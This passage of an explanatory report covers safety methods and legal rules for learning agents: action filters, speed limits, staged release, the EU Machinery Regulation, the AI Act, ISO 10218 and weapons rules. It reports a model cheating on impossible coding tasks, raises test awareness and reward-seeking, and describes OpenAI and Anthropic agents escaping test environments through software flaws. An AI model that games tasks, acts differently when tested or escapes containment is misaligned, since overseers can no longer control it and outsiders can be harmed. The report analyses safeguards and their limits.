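| 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit | Better on 44, by 9.1 percentage points on average over all 53; 30 significant improvements and 3 significant declines |
| 16 of those evaluations, built from real user data | Better on 14, by 3.6 points on average over all 16 |
| Training on health conversations only, tested on 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17 |
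| Refusals in everyday conversation | 2.7%, up from 1.5% |
| Refusals on the alignment evaluations | 23.9%, up from 13.2% |

The health-only result is the most striking because the model also cheated less on impossible programming tasks. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, which is still poor. Training on the same mixed-subject conversations with a general reward for helpfulness produced no significant gain, so what the grader rewarded mattered more than the variety of scenarios. Scores on the science, mathematics and programming tests did not fall.

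The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models had answered, so its extra refusals don't explain all of the improvement. Test awareness is harder to rule out. The model improved less on real user data, as one would expect if it behaved best when a question looked like a test, although those evaluations may differ in other ways. No outside group appears to have replicated the study.

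Training of this kind might make a model-based planner less inclined to cheat, but a reward-seeker would also do well at it because the grader rewards good conduct. The training also offers little protection against misuse. When the researchers deliberately trained the model to give bad medical advice, its score on one health test fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a version from before RL. Outside health, its behaviour held up much better than the earlier version's, but this difference could be due to RL in general rather than to beneficial traits. A small network that only flies a drone can't be trained this way, because it can't learn truthfulness from conversations.

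### Limits that do not depend on the policy

A safety limit built into separate hardware or software works regardless of what goal the agent has learned, as long as the agent can't change the limit. The most useful limit is on speed, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The Delft racing drone has about 385 joules of kinetic energy at its top speed and 12 joules at 5 metres per second, though the same flight takes five to six times as long at the lower speed. A force limit similarly reduces the harm a robot arm can do, and a boundary on the map keeps a machine away from places where nobody has tested it.

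For software agents, the equivalent is network access. A list of permitted addresses is a stronger limit than an instruction to stay off the internet, but it fails if the agent has the skills to get around it. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting software flaws while being tested on that skill.

An action filter is more selective. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. A filter for the warehouse robot might allow a speed only if the robot could still stop before reaching the nearest person. With the same reaction time and braking as before (0.3 seconds and 1.5 metres per second squared), a robot half a metre from someone standing still could travel at up to about 0.85 metres per second. The filter doesn't use any information about the robot's goal, so it works equally well against clumsiness, a wrong goal and a reward-seeking planner. But it depends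 on accurate estimates of reaction time and braking. If dust cuts the braking to 1 metre per second squared, a robot travelling at the maximum permitted speed would hit the person at about half a metre per second.

Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues tried a related method on a real four-legged robot in 2022. One policy learned new ways of walking, and a second took over whenever a model predicted that the first was about to break a safety limit. In simulation, this led to 48.6% fewer falls than other methods, with equal or better reward. The physical robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of learning. A good filter can therefore work with little or no loss of performance. However, falls are easy to define and predict, and a filter that prevents them does not protect a person standing next to the robot.

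A safeguard that checks each action separately also misses harm that builds up from acceptable actions. The rescue drone could keep a permitted distance at every moment and still herd a frightened walker towards the cliff.

Human stop controls can catch some of what filters miss, if the machine is slow enough for a person to react. A racing drone flies another 28 metres if someone takes a second to press the button. Stopping must also be safe, so a flying machine needs a command to hover or land. If the Delft drone's power is cut at a height of 20 metres, it falls with about 190 joules of energy, half of what it carries at racing speed. All these limits are harder for a misuser to remove when the manufacturer has built them into hardware.

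### Staged release and learning after release

Staged release limits how many people a missed fault can affect. Suppose a robot has a fault that causes a collision once in 10,000 working hours. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would cause about 30 collisions in the first month. Fifty robots would cause one or two on average, with a 78% chance of at least one, and the developer could then pause the release and repair the remaining robots before shipping them. Staged release works for machines the developer can recall, but does much less for a downloadable policy, because users may already have copies the developer can't recall after the first stage.

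If an agent keeps learning, each update is in effect a new release. The simplest safeguard is to freeze the policy in use, send its experience back to the developer, retrain it in simulation and approve the result before installing it. A robot updated this way adapts more slowly, perhaps monthly instead of daily, but testers always know which policy it is using around people.

Sheth and colleagues suggest looser controls for systems that must keep exploring, such as keeping new behaviour within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe, or limiting how much may change from one version to the next. The second control is weaker, because fifty updates that each change 2% of a robot's decisions could together change nearly all of them while each stays within the limit. Developers should measure the distance from the last version that people approved. They also need a measure that reflects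 danger, since a robot that changes one decision in a thousand may have changed its decision about kneeling people.

### When legal duties begin

Most rules for machines begin with a sale or first use, by which time an agent has finished learning in its simulator.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers and sellers of machines in the EU | Before sale or first use |
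| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that provide such models in the EU | Disputed: at the start of training, or at release |
| ISO 10218 | Companies that adopt it or whose customers require it | Design of the robot and its workplace |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Before formal development of a weapon, and again before its use |
| Export controls | Exporters | When goods, software or know-how go abroad |

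The Machinery Regulation is the most important rule for robots in Europe. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then its 2006 predecessor remains in force. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" will have to log safety-related decisions and ensure that people can still intervene. If a self-learning component performs a safety function, such as detecting people, the maker will need an outside assessor to certify it, according to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*.

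This gives makers a reason to handle safety with a simple, separate controller, which is also better engineering. But the learned policy steering the robot can then go without the strictest checks. The regulation also requires makers to assess hazards they can foresee from a machine's intended evolution, which is difficult for an open-ended agent. A "substantial modification" after sale triggers a new assessment, but the definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not plan. A company that planned for its robot to keep learning could therefore argue that what the robot learned was not a substantial modification.

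The AI Act was going to add its own duties for high-risk machines, but an amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026 that, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, removes machinery from the Act's direct application and leaves the European Commission to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. For learning robots, much therefore depends on requirements the Commission still has to write. The National Law Review reports that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for other high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027.

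### Does the AI Act cover accidents during tests?

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable and could apply to a robot's language-model planner. The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents prompted the first dispute over the rules' scope. Apollo Research quotes the disputed exemption, which covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service.

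Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has gone into service. A legal commentary on Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) identifies a second obstacle to applying the EU AI Act, which is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

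The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An unnamed official gave a narrower answer in an interview cited by Bot Mutiny, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

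One could also argue that the exemption does not apply here because it excludes testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* discusses how live data or use on site can turn a laboratory exercise into such a test. OpenAI did not mean to test anything on Hugging Face, so this argument works only if a test is classified by its effect rather than its design.

On the wording alone, Scannell's argument is stronger when a test stays inside the laboratory. The official's position is easier to defend when a model escapes, because the exemption protects research and not damage to outsiders. But a rule that takes effect at the escape comes too late to prevent it, so prevention depends on the broader claim about a model's whole life. The AI Office is already acting as if it can ask about this. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*,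 its requests cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The same uncertainty affects reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar future incidents may not be reportable. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

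Even the Commission's broad reading would not cover most game and robot agents. The Delft drone's control network, for example, is not a general-purpose model. A company could train a pursuit policy in simulation for years and have no duties under these rules until it sold a machine or tested one among people.

### Robot standards

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the workplace around it. The 2025 editions of both parts include earlier guidance, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share space with people. That guidance limits how hard a robot may press on a person, for example to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face.

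Where contact would be too dangerous, the robot has to keep enough distance to stop in time, even if a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The warehouse robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, needs 1.2 metres and 1.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when they are about 3.3 metres apart. At 0.5 metres per second, it can start braking at 1.3 metres. In a crowded aisle, the robot would therefore have to slow down by two-thirds. These figures leave out the standard's extra margins for sensor error.

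Such rules apply to the finished machine however it learned, so they help against failures that no one can trace to training. They include little guidance on testing a policy that may pursue the wrong goal. They also suit humanoids poorly, because a conventional emergency stop cuts the power, and a humanoid without power falls over and could hit the person who pressed the button. In 2025 ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

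### Weapons and exports

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before formal development and again before use. A system whose operation changes, for instance through machine learning, must be tested again. Civilian rules largely lack this kind of renewed approval. However, the directive applies only to the Defense Department, and research such as the AlphaDogfight Trials can take place before the first review it requires.

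No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks on them. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Drafts discussed in 2025 included limits on targets, duration and area. These limits would apply to a simulation-trained drone as much as to any other, but they would cover its design and use more than its training in a simulator.

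Export controls are the only rules discussed here that directly target who obtains a technology, and they work best for hardware. The strictest controls of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries, apply to drones and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so they don't cover small drones. In January 2025 the US government introduced a licence requirement for exporting the parameters of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May it announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

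A racing policy would never have met a threshold like that. Training a network of about 10,000 parameters for a billion steps, at six operations per parameter per step, takes 6 × 10^13 operations, less than a trillionth of the threshold. The rule also exempted published models, and US controls generally don't cover software that anyone can download. An open simulator for a common drone could therefore usually be exported freely, regardless of what someone then trained in it.
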